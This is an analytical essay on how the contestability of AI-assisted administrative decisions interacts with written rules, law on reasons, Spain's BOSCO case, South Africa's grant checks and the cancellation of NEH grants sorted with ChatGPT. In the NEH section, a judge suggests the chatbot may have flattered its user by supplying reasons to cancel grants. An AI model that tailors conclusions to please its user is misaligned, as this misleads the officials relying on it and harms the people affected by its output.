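# Do explicit rules make AI-assisted administrative decisions legally contestable?

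## How a hybrid system decides, and what it takes to challenge the decision

Administrative decisions are rulings by public bodies about particular people and firms, such as whether a household gets a benefit, a builder gets a permit, or a public health scheme pays for an operation. Most of them apply general criteria to a single case file. Governments have used software to apply such criteria for decades. More recently, they have begun using large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary prose, to read the files, a task the older software left to people.

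A *hybrid system* combines explicit rules with an AI model. People write the *rule layer* in advance, setting out the criteria, thresholds and exceptions in code, a manual or a prompt (the written instructions given to a model). In the *interpretation step*, a model then turns the material in the file into the facts and categories needed to apply the rules.

A decision is *contestable* if the person subject to it can learn its grounds, dispute them before someone with the power to change the decision, and obtain a remedy. Written rules can help because a claimant can read a rule and argue about it. How much they help depends on where the model is used in the process and which part of the decision the claimant disputes.

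### Three designs

One design keeps the rules in code and uses the model only to supply the facts. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) traces the coding of rules to 1986, when Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. Such a program can only reason about facts already entered in its format. In 2023, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed using software to extract the facts from ordinary text and pass them to the coded rules. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) places this step in a line of research on tax statutes.

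*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) demonstrates a hybrid system on a Chinese drug prosecution. Two model agents, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, read the same narrative and separately extract structured facts: the drug was MDMA, it weighed 6.0 grams, the buyer paid 1,000 yuan over WeChat, and the defendant surrendered voluntarily. Another component translates those facts into logical statements, and a solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together) applies the coded statute to them. The use of two opposed agents suggests the designers expected that the facts might differ depending on who extracts them, even with the whole statute in code.

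A second design puts the rules in a prompt and lets the model apply them itself. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes this as standard practice in content moderation and compliance work, where an organisation pastes its official policy into the prompt and a model classifies each item in one pass. This keeps the policy document as the single authoritative text, and nothing has to be retrained when the policy changes. In the paper's own setup, the model returns a short rationale, the identifiers of the clauses it cites, and the decision. This output resembles a rule trace, which lists the rules a system applied and the inputs each one received, but the model writes the citations in the same pass as the decision, so they are only its own account of what it did. The process also doesn't separate finding the facts from applying the rules.

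In the remaining design, the model drafts a decision for an official to sign. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, gives the example of a building permit. The applicant files documents electronically in a standard format, the authority feeds the information into the system, and the model drafts a complete decision with its explanation. A competent official then checks the draft and issues it, changes it or writes something completely different. In Pesch's account, the model may determine the outcome as it writes, or another component, such as coded rules, may determine the outcome first and the model only explains it. An applicant would have trouble telling from the decision letter which method was used.

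The signature matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applies to *solely automated decisions*, which are made without *meaningful human involvement*. Human involvement is meaningful when the person has the authority, information and time to reach a different result.

### A transfer from a sister

Suppose an agency refuses a benefit to anyone whose monthly income exceeds 1,500 euros, not counting loans. A claimant earns 1,300 euros a month and receives another 400 from her sister. The 400 euros puts her over the limit unless it is a loan.

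| | Model labels the transfer income | Model labels the transfer a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Counted from the sister | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Limit | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Result | Refused | Granted |

In the refused case the rule trace reads "1,700 exceeds 1,500". The claimant and a judge can both check the arithmetic, and it is correct. But the claimant disputes the label on the 400, and that label entered the trace as an input from the interpretation step. If a fuller log included the line "transfer from sister: income", she would at least know what to argue about, but not why the model chose that label over the other one.

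This can happen even when the model works well. "Income" and "loan" are *open-textured terms*, legal terms whose application to a case needs judgement, and a bank statement that shows a name and an amount does not settle which of them fits. A human caseworker reading the same statement would have the same difficulty, but might phone to ask what the payment was.

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Decide* that early legal expert systems represented a statute as a decision tree with a node for each legally relevant fact, and deferred when a fact was missing. A hybrid system can lose that safeguard because, although the coded rule would still stop at an empty field, the model fills the field in. Afane and colleagues study unemployment insurance, where files have many such gaps, and the AI platforms they tested mostly ruled anyway.

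One case concerns a worker who quit after the employer cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25. Colorado's guidance makes eligibility depend partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable", and tells adjudicators to consider whether it applied to one worker or everyone in the same class. The file doesn't include that information.

Older automated systems did not always defer. In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. According to Afane and colleagues, its designers had given it no way to recognise when evidence was thin.

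### Four places where the decision can go wrong

The coded rule may misstate the law. For example, a programmer might leave out a statutory exemption for the first 500 euros of family support. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy distortions in the software. Simpson and colleagues stress that their engine is exactly consistent with the rules as written, so a wrongly written rule will produce the same wrong answer every time. This consistency has an advantage for claimants, because a single successful challenge can expose the error for everyone it affects.

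The system may misread the facts, as the claimant says it did with her sister's money. Such an error affects only one case and can occur even when the rule layer is flawless, so publishing the rule layer would not help her.

A decision can also be wrong because the rule was misapplied, even when the rule and the facts are both right. Running the rules as code largely prevents this, but putting them in a prompt does not, especially where exceptions nest. Simpson and colleagues tested rules of the form "A must hold unless B applies, unless C overrides B" and found that leading models sometimes failed to follow the chain of exceptions. Several of these failures disappeared between March and April 2026, although the model name stayed the same and no change was announced. (The three work for Aethis, a company whose product runs such rules in code, so they have an interest in code comparing well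 with prompts.) *Know Your Limits* (2026) tests for this kind of error separately by comparing a model's answers with a solver's, which distinguishes mistakes in formalising a legal text from mistakes in reasoning over it.

Finally, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Pesch argues that because a model predicts likely words, the reasons given in a decision it generates always differ from the reasons why it generated that decision. Even a lawful refusal could result from something irrelevant, such as the applicant's street, if past refusals in the training data cluster there. Rystrøm and colleagues argue more cautiously that a model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the basis of the decision, but can still be persuasive because it is fluent.

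Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. In *Department of Commerce v New York*, the litigation over adding a citizenship question to the US census, the District Court found that the Secretary of Commerce had acted on a pretextual rationale. According to the syllabus, which Cetient reproduces, the court reached this finding after looking at additional material showing that the Secretary's staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before persuading the Justice Department to do so. People leave emails and can testify, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a model.

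On one view, this last kind of error matters less than it seems. Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022) argues that administrative law has never required a causal account of how a decision came about, even from a human caseworker. The law requires a statement of the legal basis that is good enough for the applicant to reapply or appeal, and the paper argues that an AI-assisted decision should meet that same standard, "no more, no less". Pesch reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that an official who checks a model's draft can adopt its reasoning. Using the model then explains only why the decision came faster. But if no one meaningfully checks the draft, Pesch concludes, the generated reasons cannot satisfy the duty to give reasons.

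Both arguments have force, and both keep a human at the end of the process. But an official can only adopt reasons that are in the draft. If the draft gives the claimant's income as 1,700 euros without explanation, the official who signs it adopts a conclusion about the sister's transfer for which no human or machine has stated a reason. The *Verfassungsblog* piece partly acknowledges this problem, noting that current explanations are often boilerplate and that its proposal might lock them in.

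### What a challenge needs

Contestability has five parts, and a claimant who lacks any one of them is more or less stuck.

She needs to be told that a decision has been made and that she can dispute it. In California, counties must send benefit claimants a Notice of Action that explains the legal basis for approving, denying, reducing or terminating their benefits. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), this notice is often the only publicly visible justification for how the county applied the rules. She also needs reasons for the decision, which in her case must include why the 400 euros were labelled as they were.

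She also needs a *record*, the material a reviewing body can use to reconstruct how the agency decided. For a paper file, that means the application, the evidence and the caseworker's notes. For a hybrid system, it would have to include what the model extracted, the prompt it was given and the version of the model that ran. The version matters because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as Simpson and colleagues found, so rerunning the file six months later may not reproduce the decision under appeal.

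The claimant next needs a reviewer with the power to change the result. A reviewer who can only confirm that the system followed its rules cannot help her, because the system did follow them. The reviewer must be able to look at the bank statement, hear from the sister and relabel the transfer. The claimant also needs a remedy, which might be payment of the benefit or an order that sends the case back to the agency. Such an order is a weak remedy if the agency runs the same file through the same model again.

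### The duty to give reasons in four legal systems

The *duty to give reasons* legally requires a public body to state the grounds of a decision well enough for them to be challenged and reviewed. Mashaw (2012) treats it as common and important in both EU and US administrative law, but somewhat under-theorised. Its strength varies a good deal from place to place.

The leading US authority is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court faulted an agency for rescinding a car-safety rule without considering an alternative and for relying on a finding inconsistent with the evidence in the record (Pierce 2026). Courts have since required agencies to give reasoned decisions, including an explanation when they change direction. According to Open Casebook's *The Basic Principles of the Appellate Review Model*, the preconditions of judicial review are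 essentially a record of what the agency did and reasons for it. Under an older case, *SEC v Chenery* (1943), a court judges the decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

EU law states the duty to give reasons most directly, in Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 296(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. National statutes such as section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act impose their own versions. The Court of Justice requires authorities to disclose their reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion". Pesch takes this to mean that they must disclose all the relevant facts, legal norms and decisive considerations. The requirements are particularly low, however, where a decision follows a consistent practice, and a benefits office that refuses thousands of people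 over the same income limit could well argue that its refusals do.

In the UK, by contrast, public authorities have no general common law duty to give reasons, though fairness may require them and legislation often does. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in the leading case, *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). Dover's councillors had allowed 521 homes in a protected landscape where their own planning officers had recommended 365, without properly explaining why. Where the duty exists, the test is whether the reasons leave "genuine doubt" about what the authority decided and why. The court also accepted that when a committee follows its officers' report, one can normally infer that it adopted the officers' reasons. An agency whose staff sign model-written drafts would presumably want courts to infer that the staff adopted the reasons in the drafts.

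The judgment draws on an earlier case, *Doody*, about a prisoner serving a mandatory life sentence. Lord Mustill said that without the Home Secretary's reasons, the prisoner had "virtually no means" of finding out whether the decision-making had gone wrong. The claimant with the sister is in much the same position if she receives only the total and the limit.

Canadian law may suit the claimant best. Under the leading case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), courts review both the outcome and the rationale. The passage in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review* refers to "justification, transparency and intelligibility within the decision-making process". Daly's *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law* highlights the description of reasons as the "primary mechanism" by which decision-makers show that a decision is reasonable. Reasons must also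 respond to the central issues the parties raised, which Administrative Law Matters' *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals* interprets as a duty to show that the decision-maker listened. So if the claimant wrote on her form that the money was a loan, a letter that repeats "1,700 exceeds 1,500" does not address that claim. If she never mentioned the loan, her challenge on this ground is much weaker.

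### The case for writing the rules down

Supporters of an explicit rule layer make three main claims for it. The first is that it treats applicants equally, because coded rules give the same output for the same input. Pesch notes that general-purpose language models can return conflicting answers to an identical prompt, granting a permit on one run and denying it on the next, although newer settings have reduced the problem. An agency that treats two similar applicants this differently risks breaching the principle of equality.

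They also point to traceability, which Rystrøm and colleagues list among the benefits of hand-coded systems. Simpson and colleagues have the most developed version of the argument. Uncertainty about what the law requires never goes away, they say, but coding the rules moves it from the moment of decision, where it is silent, to the moment of drafting, where experts can test the rules against sample cases before anyone relies on them. This seems right to me-

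 at least for mistakes in the rules themselves. A tester can run ten thousand imaginary claimants past a 1,500-euro limit and see who fails.

The third claim is that explicit rules allow democratic control. A legislature can debate a limit of 1,500 euros, newspapers can criticise it, and a minister can raise it. Rystrøm and colleagues treat this openness of decision logic to public scrutiny as a core public value. The "rules as code" movement, which has government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany, aims to publish legal rules in executable form. In the United States, the Beeck Center's *Potential and Progress for Benefits Eligibility* argues that this would make benefit delivery fairer and narrow the gap between policy and service.

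Each claim is weaker at the interpretation step. A rule that treats claimants equally does little for two people with identical transfers if the model labels one transfer a loan and the other income. Being able to read a rule also does not show people how it will affect claimants in practice. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule is neutral on its face but may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave. Thousands of simple rules can also interact in ways that no reader can follow.

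Democratic control is also difficult because models, rather than people, may write the rules. Simpson and colleagues use a model to draft the coded rules that their engine runs, and experts review them afterwards. To remedy vague policies, Badhe and Tiwari have a second model study a few hundred labelled examples and write a "playbook" of extra rules and exceptions. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments in which commercial models translated food-assistance and Medicaid policy into summaries, pseudocode or code. Human reviewers can catch many drafting errors, but only in rules that are written down. In the invented case, the legislature chose the 1,500-euro figure, but the working test for whether a sister's money is a loan may exist only in the model's behaviour.

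## Fixed rules that claimants could not contest: Spain's BOSCO and South Africa's relief grant

Written rules can fail claimants even when no language model is involved. In Spain, the BOSCO program checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. In South Africa, automated checks of bank accounts and government databases determine who receives a monthly relief grant. Both systems apply fixed criteria to data that a bank or the state already holds, so they are close to a pure test of what explicit rules achieve on their own. Both refused people who met the criteria, and in both countries the problem reached a court only when an organisation with lawyers brought a case.

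### How BOSCO refused people

Spain introduced the discount, the *bono social*, in 2009. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, from the European free-software charity FSFE, a 2016 court ruling forced the government to tighten the eligibility rules, and existing recipients had until the end of 2018 to register again. BOSCO, which belongs to the Ministry for the Ecological Transition, assessed the new applications. It approved close to 1.5 million households, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million that met the criteria. Those figures don't measure BOSCO's error rate, since many households presumably never reapplied.

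Applicants never dealt with BOSCO directly. Their electricity supplier ran the check and granted or refused the discount according to the result. Tahirí Moreno (2025) writes in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública* that applicants who were refused could complain to the consumer services, but nobody heard their side before the refusal. Civio, the Madrid non-profit that later took the ministry to court, points out that BOSCO's result also came without reasons. The supplier could probably pass on little more than the result itself.

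Several refused applicants contacted Civio, which investigates failings in public administration. One was a widowed pensioner who had applied under the income test. FSFE reports that the regulations entitled her to the discount as a pensioner and widow even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO discarded her application automatically. This is consistent with BOSCO stopping at the income test without checking the other routes to eligibility, though one case can't establish that.

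In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the release of everything except the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes two of the resulting documents, a functional analysis of the system and a set of use cases. It also reports that Civio revealed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019. The errors kept eligible people from getting help, and Civio found them without seeing the code.

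### Why the state withheld the code

The transparency council's main reason was intellectual property, but it also mentioned protecting applicants and their personal data. Civio then went to court. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that eventually settled the case, the first court added public security, the state's inspection and control functions, economic and monetary policy, and the confidentiality of decision-making to those reasons in December 2021. The Audiencia Nacional, a national court, upheld that decision on the first appeal in April 2024.

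The security argument rested largely on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. The official wrote that an attacker who could study the code might find a flaw that the defenders did not know about and so could not patch or detect. Such an attacker might reach the applicants' data, which covered income, disability and whether someone was a victim of gender violence. The official also raised the possibility of attempts to reach other databases and of cryptocurrency mining on the ministry's computers. The Audiencia Nacional faulted Civio for not rebutting any of this with evidence of its own.

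The state's lawyer argued, and the Audiencia Nacional accepted, that BOSCO was only a tool inside an administrative procedure. The procedure still ended in an administrative act, and a court could review the legality of that act in the ordinary way, whatever software had helped produce it. On this view, a claimant does not need the code because she is challenging the refusal.

This argument is partly right, because a judge can decide whether a widowed pensioner qualifies for a discount without knowing anything about software. But it depends on the pensioner knowing why she was refused and being able to reach someone who can correct the decision. A power company had refused her without explanation, so in practice she had little access to ordinary review.

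### What the Supreme Court held

The Supreme Court heard Civio's appeal in July 2025 and ruled in Civio's favour in judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September. It classified the software as public information, so the transparency law applied, and then weighed the state's objections against the public's interest in seeing the code.

The court accepted that the state can hold intellectual property rights in a program. But the government had cited only a "mere risk of potential harm", in Civio's translation, without explaining the harm. The state's interest was also weaker than a company's, because BOSCO was not a product for sale. The judges added that an authority can attach conditions to access to prevent unauthorised use or disclosure. Tahirí Moreno infers that access is possible even where a private company owns the software, although a vendor's claim to trade secrecy would presumably be stronger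 than the ministry's.

The court agreed that publishing code can make a system easier to attack. But it held that this was not enough to justify withholding the code, because the same is true of any program and the state would never have to release source code. An authority must assess how vulnerable the particular system is and what an intruder could reach. BOSCO's code contained no personal data. Designers can generally foresee the risks and build defences against them, and outside experts may notice flaws that the ministry has missed. The court dismissed the remaining grounds, including monetary policy and inspection functions, as unfounded.

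Several features of BOSCO strengthened Civio's request. The program decided automatically rather than advising an official, and it gave no reasons. No independent authority supervised it. A mistake in the program would also have what the court called a "multiplier effect", because it would recur in every similar case, unlike an occasional human error.

The ruling's scope is less clear. Civio says it applies to any algorithm a public body uses in ways that affect citizens. Tahirí Moreno reads it more narrowly. The question before the court concerned only BOSCO, and the judges described a duty to give access, to a greater or lesser extent, to an algorithm's fundamental characteristics *or* its source code. An authority that explained its system properly might therefore be able to withhold the code. More case law is coming, as the same chamber agreed, a day before the BOSCO judgment, to hear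 a dispute over the code that the Madrid region uses to draw lots for public-service selection panels.

Civio won the case, but the government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's management report for that year, which lists enforcing the ruling among the aims for 2026. There appears to be no public report of a release since then, so it remains unknown whether BOSCO contains errors beyond those Civio found in 2019. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported that Civio was preparing new requests based on the judgment, with social security and employment-service algorithms among its priorities.

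### When every deposit counts as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about 23 US dollars, to roughly 8 million people. Applicants must be aged 18 to 59 and have "insufficient means", which the regulations define as not receiving "income or financial support". The threshold is R624 a month.

The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) quotes the regulations for checking applicants' income. The social security agency, SASSA, could rely on the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire, check government databases for signs of income, and ask the banks. Under rules issued in April 2022, the bank's answer prevailed if it conflicted with the databases. People could apply only online.

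The bank check added up the money that had entered the applicant's account that month and disqualified anyone whose total exceeded R624, regardless of why the money had been sent. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received for someone else.

Suppose a woman without work borrows R500 from her sister and receives R200 on behalf of a neighbour who has no bank account. She has earned nothing, but the check puts her over the limit because R700 has entered her account. The invented claimant who received 400 euros from a sister had a similar problem, but the model in that example had two possible labels for the transfer, while the South African check had only one.

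The High Court later held that using deposits to measure income was wrong in law, though counting a loan as income looks like a factual error. The regulations used the open-textured term "income", which somebody had replaced with deposits because a computer could count them. The check applied this substitute consistently to every applicant.

The database check compared applicants with the records of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the Home Affairs department. All parties accepted that these records were often out of date, so someone who had left a scheme could still appear to be on it. The organisations challenging the system cited a 2021 report by a research unit, SALDRU, which suggested that outdated unemployment data could cause about 35% of eligible claimants to be wrongly rejected. The government replied that people should keep their details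 up to date. Judge Leonard Twala, who heard the case, called it absurd to put that duty on applicants when the databases belonged to the state.

Applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Bank checks can't explain the whole drop, because the government had also lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350 and stopped accepting applications by other routes. It raised the threshold to R624 only after Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court.

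### An appeal that could not hear evidence

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal. On paper, this gave her a reviewer who could change the result, which every claimant needs. But regulation 6(c) barred her from giving the tribunal "any evidence or information which was not provided to the Agency" when she applied.

The application form made this worse. Applicants had to state how much money they had received in the past month, including gifts and help from anyone, but the online process let them upload only the items it required. The woman in the example could not attach a note from her sister when she applied, and she could not submit it on appeal because it had not been part of her application. The tribunal would look at the same R700 and, unless it questioned the deposit rule itself, reach the same answer.

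Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the organisations that brought the case put wrongful exclusions from database errors at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99% in their submissions to the appeal court. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit. The government itself accepted that the databases were unreliable, so the high rejection rate probably doesn't mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, though in principle it could. If even one appellant in ten had been eligible, a tribunal able to hear their evidence should have allowed far more than one appeal in a hundred.

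### The High Court's ruling and the appeal against it

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants started court proceedings in 2023. The institute says 79 grant applicants provided affidavits supporting the case. Judge Twala ruled largely in the two groups' favour on 23 January 2025.

Twala held that "income" means money a person receives regularly for work or from investments, and that "financial support" means regular support from the state or from someone with a legal duty to provide it. Neither term covers a one-off payment. Under these definitions, the woman with R700 in her account had no income, and her sister's help would count against her only if the sister had a legal duty to support her and did so regularly.

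The High Court of South Africa found the bank and database checks unfair and unreasonable, and held that the bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The bank check was faulty because it could not consider what a deposit was for. Automation itself was not the central objection. Judge Twala agreed that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and he rejected the organisations' challenge to the questions on the form, which he considered legitimate. He also rejected the online-only rule and the government's suggestion that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a relative or their Chief.

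The government had conceded before judgment that the appeal was too narrow. It then relied on a future, wider appeal to answer several other complaints. If a bank check wrongly excluded someone, or the bank and the databases disagreed, a tribunal hearing fresh evidence could resolve the dispute. This is a serious defence, and many agencies could make it. Automated checks would handle most cases cheaply, and people would handle the disputed ones. Judge Twala replied that the delay between application and appeal would itself harm applicants, who by definition had almost nothing to live on. One could add that the design makes the poorest people correct the state's records one by one. Still, the judge also wanted the wider appeal, with a complete rehearing on the merits. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the ruling required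 the government to let refused applicants submit new evidence.

Twala went further and found that the barriers were intended to limit the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had insufficient means but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. The National Treasury denied that motive and described the checks as protection against fraud and waste. It also warned that excluding loans and gifts from "income" could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. Whatever the motive, "income" was undefined, and a rule with such a large potential effect on spending was being applied through a bank check, where few voters or legislators would think to look for it.

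The bank check's consistency probably helped its opponents, because a few dozen affidavits were enough to show how it affected everyone. If a language model had classified some deposits as loans and others as income, the agency could have answered that each affidavit described an isolated mistake. The organisations would have needed statistics on thousands of decisions to show a pattern.

None of this has yet reached claimants. Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and in South Africa an appeal ordinarily suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026,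 *South Africa*). The court reserved judgment. It had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, and the government was holding back its plan for a permanent basic income until it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### Does a claimant need the source code?

Years earlier, a Dutch court had dealt with a related problem and required disclosure of more than code. When granting permits, Dutch authorities relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups that opposed permits for livestock farms could see the results but had trouble checking how the program reached them. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, held that partly automated decisions can leave opponents in an unequal position if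 the software is a black box to them. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions built into AERIUS, fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Source code usually leaves out the data, and Civio had to ask for the code and then litigate for seven years. Dutch courts won't necessarily open every public program. FSFE describes a volunteer's failed attempt to obtain the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates, though that app isn't used to make decisions about people.

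Tahirí Moreno objects to the BOSCO judgment on the grounds that access to code helps experts rather than claimants. Most citizens can't read code, and he argues that nobody needed to in this case, because the discount depends on fixed requirements that leave no room for judgement. A claimant who can show that she meets them has shown that the refusal was wrong. But she lacked a statement of reasons and an official who would check the refusal, and access to public information can't make up for either. Spain's data protection authority has since sanctioned the ministry over BOSCO, partly because it had not guaranteed applicants human intervention.

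This seems right for the individual claimant. Being told "income above the limit" would have helped the widowed pensioner far more than thousands of lines of code, because she could have replied that the limit didn't apply to her.

But her successful complaint would have shown only that BOSCO was wrong about her, not whether the program mishandled all widowed pensioners or had failed to find her pension in a database. Someone who can read the code can often tell which, and because the program repeats its mistakes, the answer applies to everyone in the same position, including people who never complain or see the code. This is the better argument for code access, and the court's point about the multiplier effect supports it.

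The evidence from these cases supports that argument only in part. Civio found BOSCO's first errors without the code. In South Africa, the applicants' affidavits and the government's papers were enough to expose the deposit rule, and SASSA had already called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports. Reading the code would not have revealed that the unemployment records were a year or two old, because that fault lay in the data. A clear account of the criteria, test cases and some refused applicants willing to talk may be enough to find the large errors. Code is more useful for finding errors nobody has complained about and for checking whether the official account of the program is true.

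An expert's finding also helps other claimants only if the authority acts on it. The ministry could correct BOSCO and use it to recheck every past refusal. But the Supreme Court case was only about access to the code, and the court's order to release it did not reopen any refusals.

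## A rule written as a prompt: the cancelled US humanities grants

BOSCO and the South African bank check applied exact criteria that people had set in advance. In the United States in March 2025, a government employee sorted humanities grants with a much looser rule, a one-sentence question that he put to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT about each project. The question was easy to understand, but he had not defined its key term, so the model had to supply the rule's meaning as well as read the file. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, together worth over $100 million.

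The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress founded in 1965 to support scholars, writers, museums and archives. Scholarly associations and writers sued over the cancellations. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon's 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to trace the decision from the first instruction to the final letter.

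### From the executive orders to the letters

Outside experts, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review an application before NEH makes a grant. NEH rarely terminates a grant once it is made. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who later became acting chair, could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about twenty years, and in his examples the grantee had broken the terms of the award.

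On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) or "environmental justice", as far as the law allowed. In another order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". In a third, on 26 February, he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President.

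In the first review, NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as low, medium, high or "not applicable" according to how closely it related to the subjects in the orders. A rating did not by itself cancel an award.

Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government before joining the administration or had experience reviewing humanities projects. Before the meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, NEH sent the two men its staff ratings.

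Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from the spreadsheet, always with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" In that prompt, he also asked for a factual response of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and included a brief explanation. The spreadsheet in evidence has about 1,160 rows of descriptions. Fox testified that he never defined DEI for the model and did not know how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, NEH's reviews of them or the projects' websites.

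One grant supported "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI on the grounds that its description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics". The full answer, as the judge quotes it, is about 180 characters long, so it apparently exceeded the prompt's length limit. Another grant paid for a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, including detention camps and restrictions on their language and religion. ChatGPT classified that as DEI too, apparently because the project concerned an ethnic and religious minority.

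McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That could be part of it, but nobody tested the idea, and the model answered no for some projects. The prompt's wording is a simpler explanation, because almost any project about people relates to diversity or inclusion "at all" on a broad enough reading.

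Fox combined the model's answers and the staff ratings into lists that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a short "DEI Rationale". He sent them to Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chair. The termination letters went out between 1 and 3 April.

Grantees learned very little of this from the letters. The version McMahon reproduces states that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities", "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and must end to allow spending that furthers the President's agenda. It cites a fourth executive order, about eliminating activities that no statute requires, and mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The plastics historian could have had a very good answer to the allegation that the project was DEI, but the letter did not make that allegation or identify any term of the grant that the historian had broken.

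### Who made the decision

The letters carried McDonald's name, and the government maintained throughout the case that he had made the decision. McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made it.

McDonald had tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH's system. NEH's research director told grantees that "this was not an agency decision".

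McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales at his deposition, he disagreed with several. One concerned a project to digitise old medical books with liftable flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

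He also testified that he "was the final decider", but McMahon gave that little weight because his own email contradicted it and he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. She therefore did not need to decide how closely an official must check a machine's draft before signing it. Only people without legal authority over the grants knew how the reasons had been produced.

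### The three grounds, and the one left open

McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment, and DOGE had acted without statutory authority (*ultra vires*).

On free speech, the government argued that it does not have to pay for ideas it dislikes. McMahon accepted that Congress can decide what to fund, and that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But she ruled that Congress set up NEH to support private scholars' work, and that the government may not withdraw that support because it disagrees with their viewpoint. By her count, the government cancelled 1,057 grants solely because Fox's process had marked them as DEI. She found that it committed a second violation by targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration.

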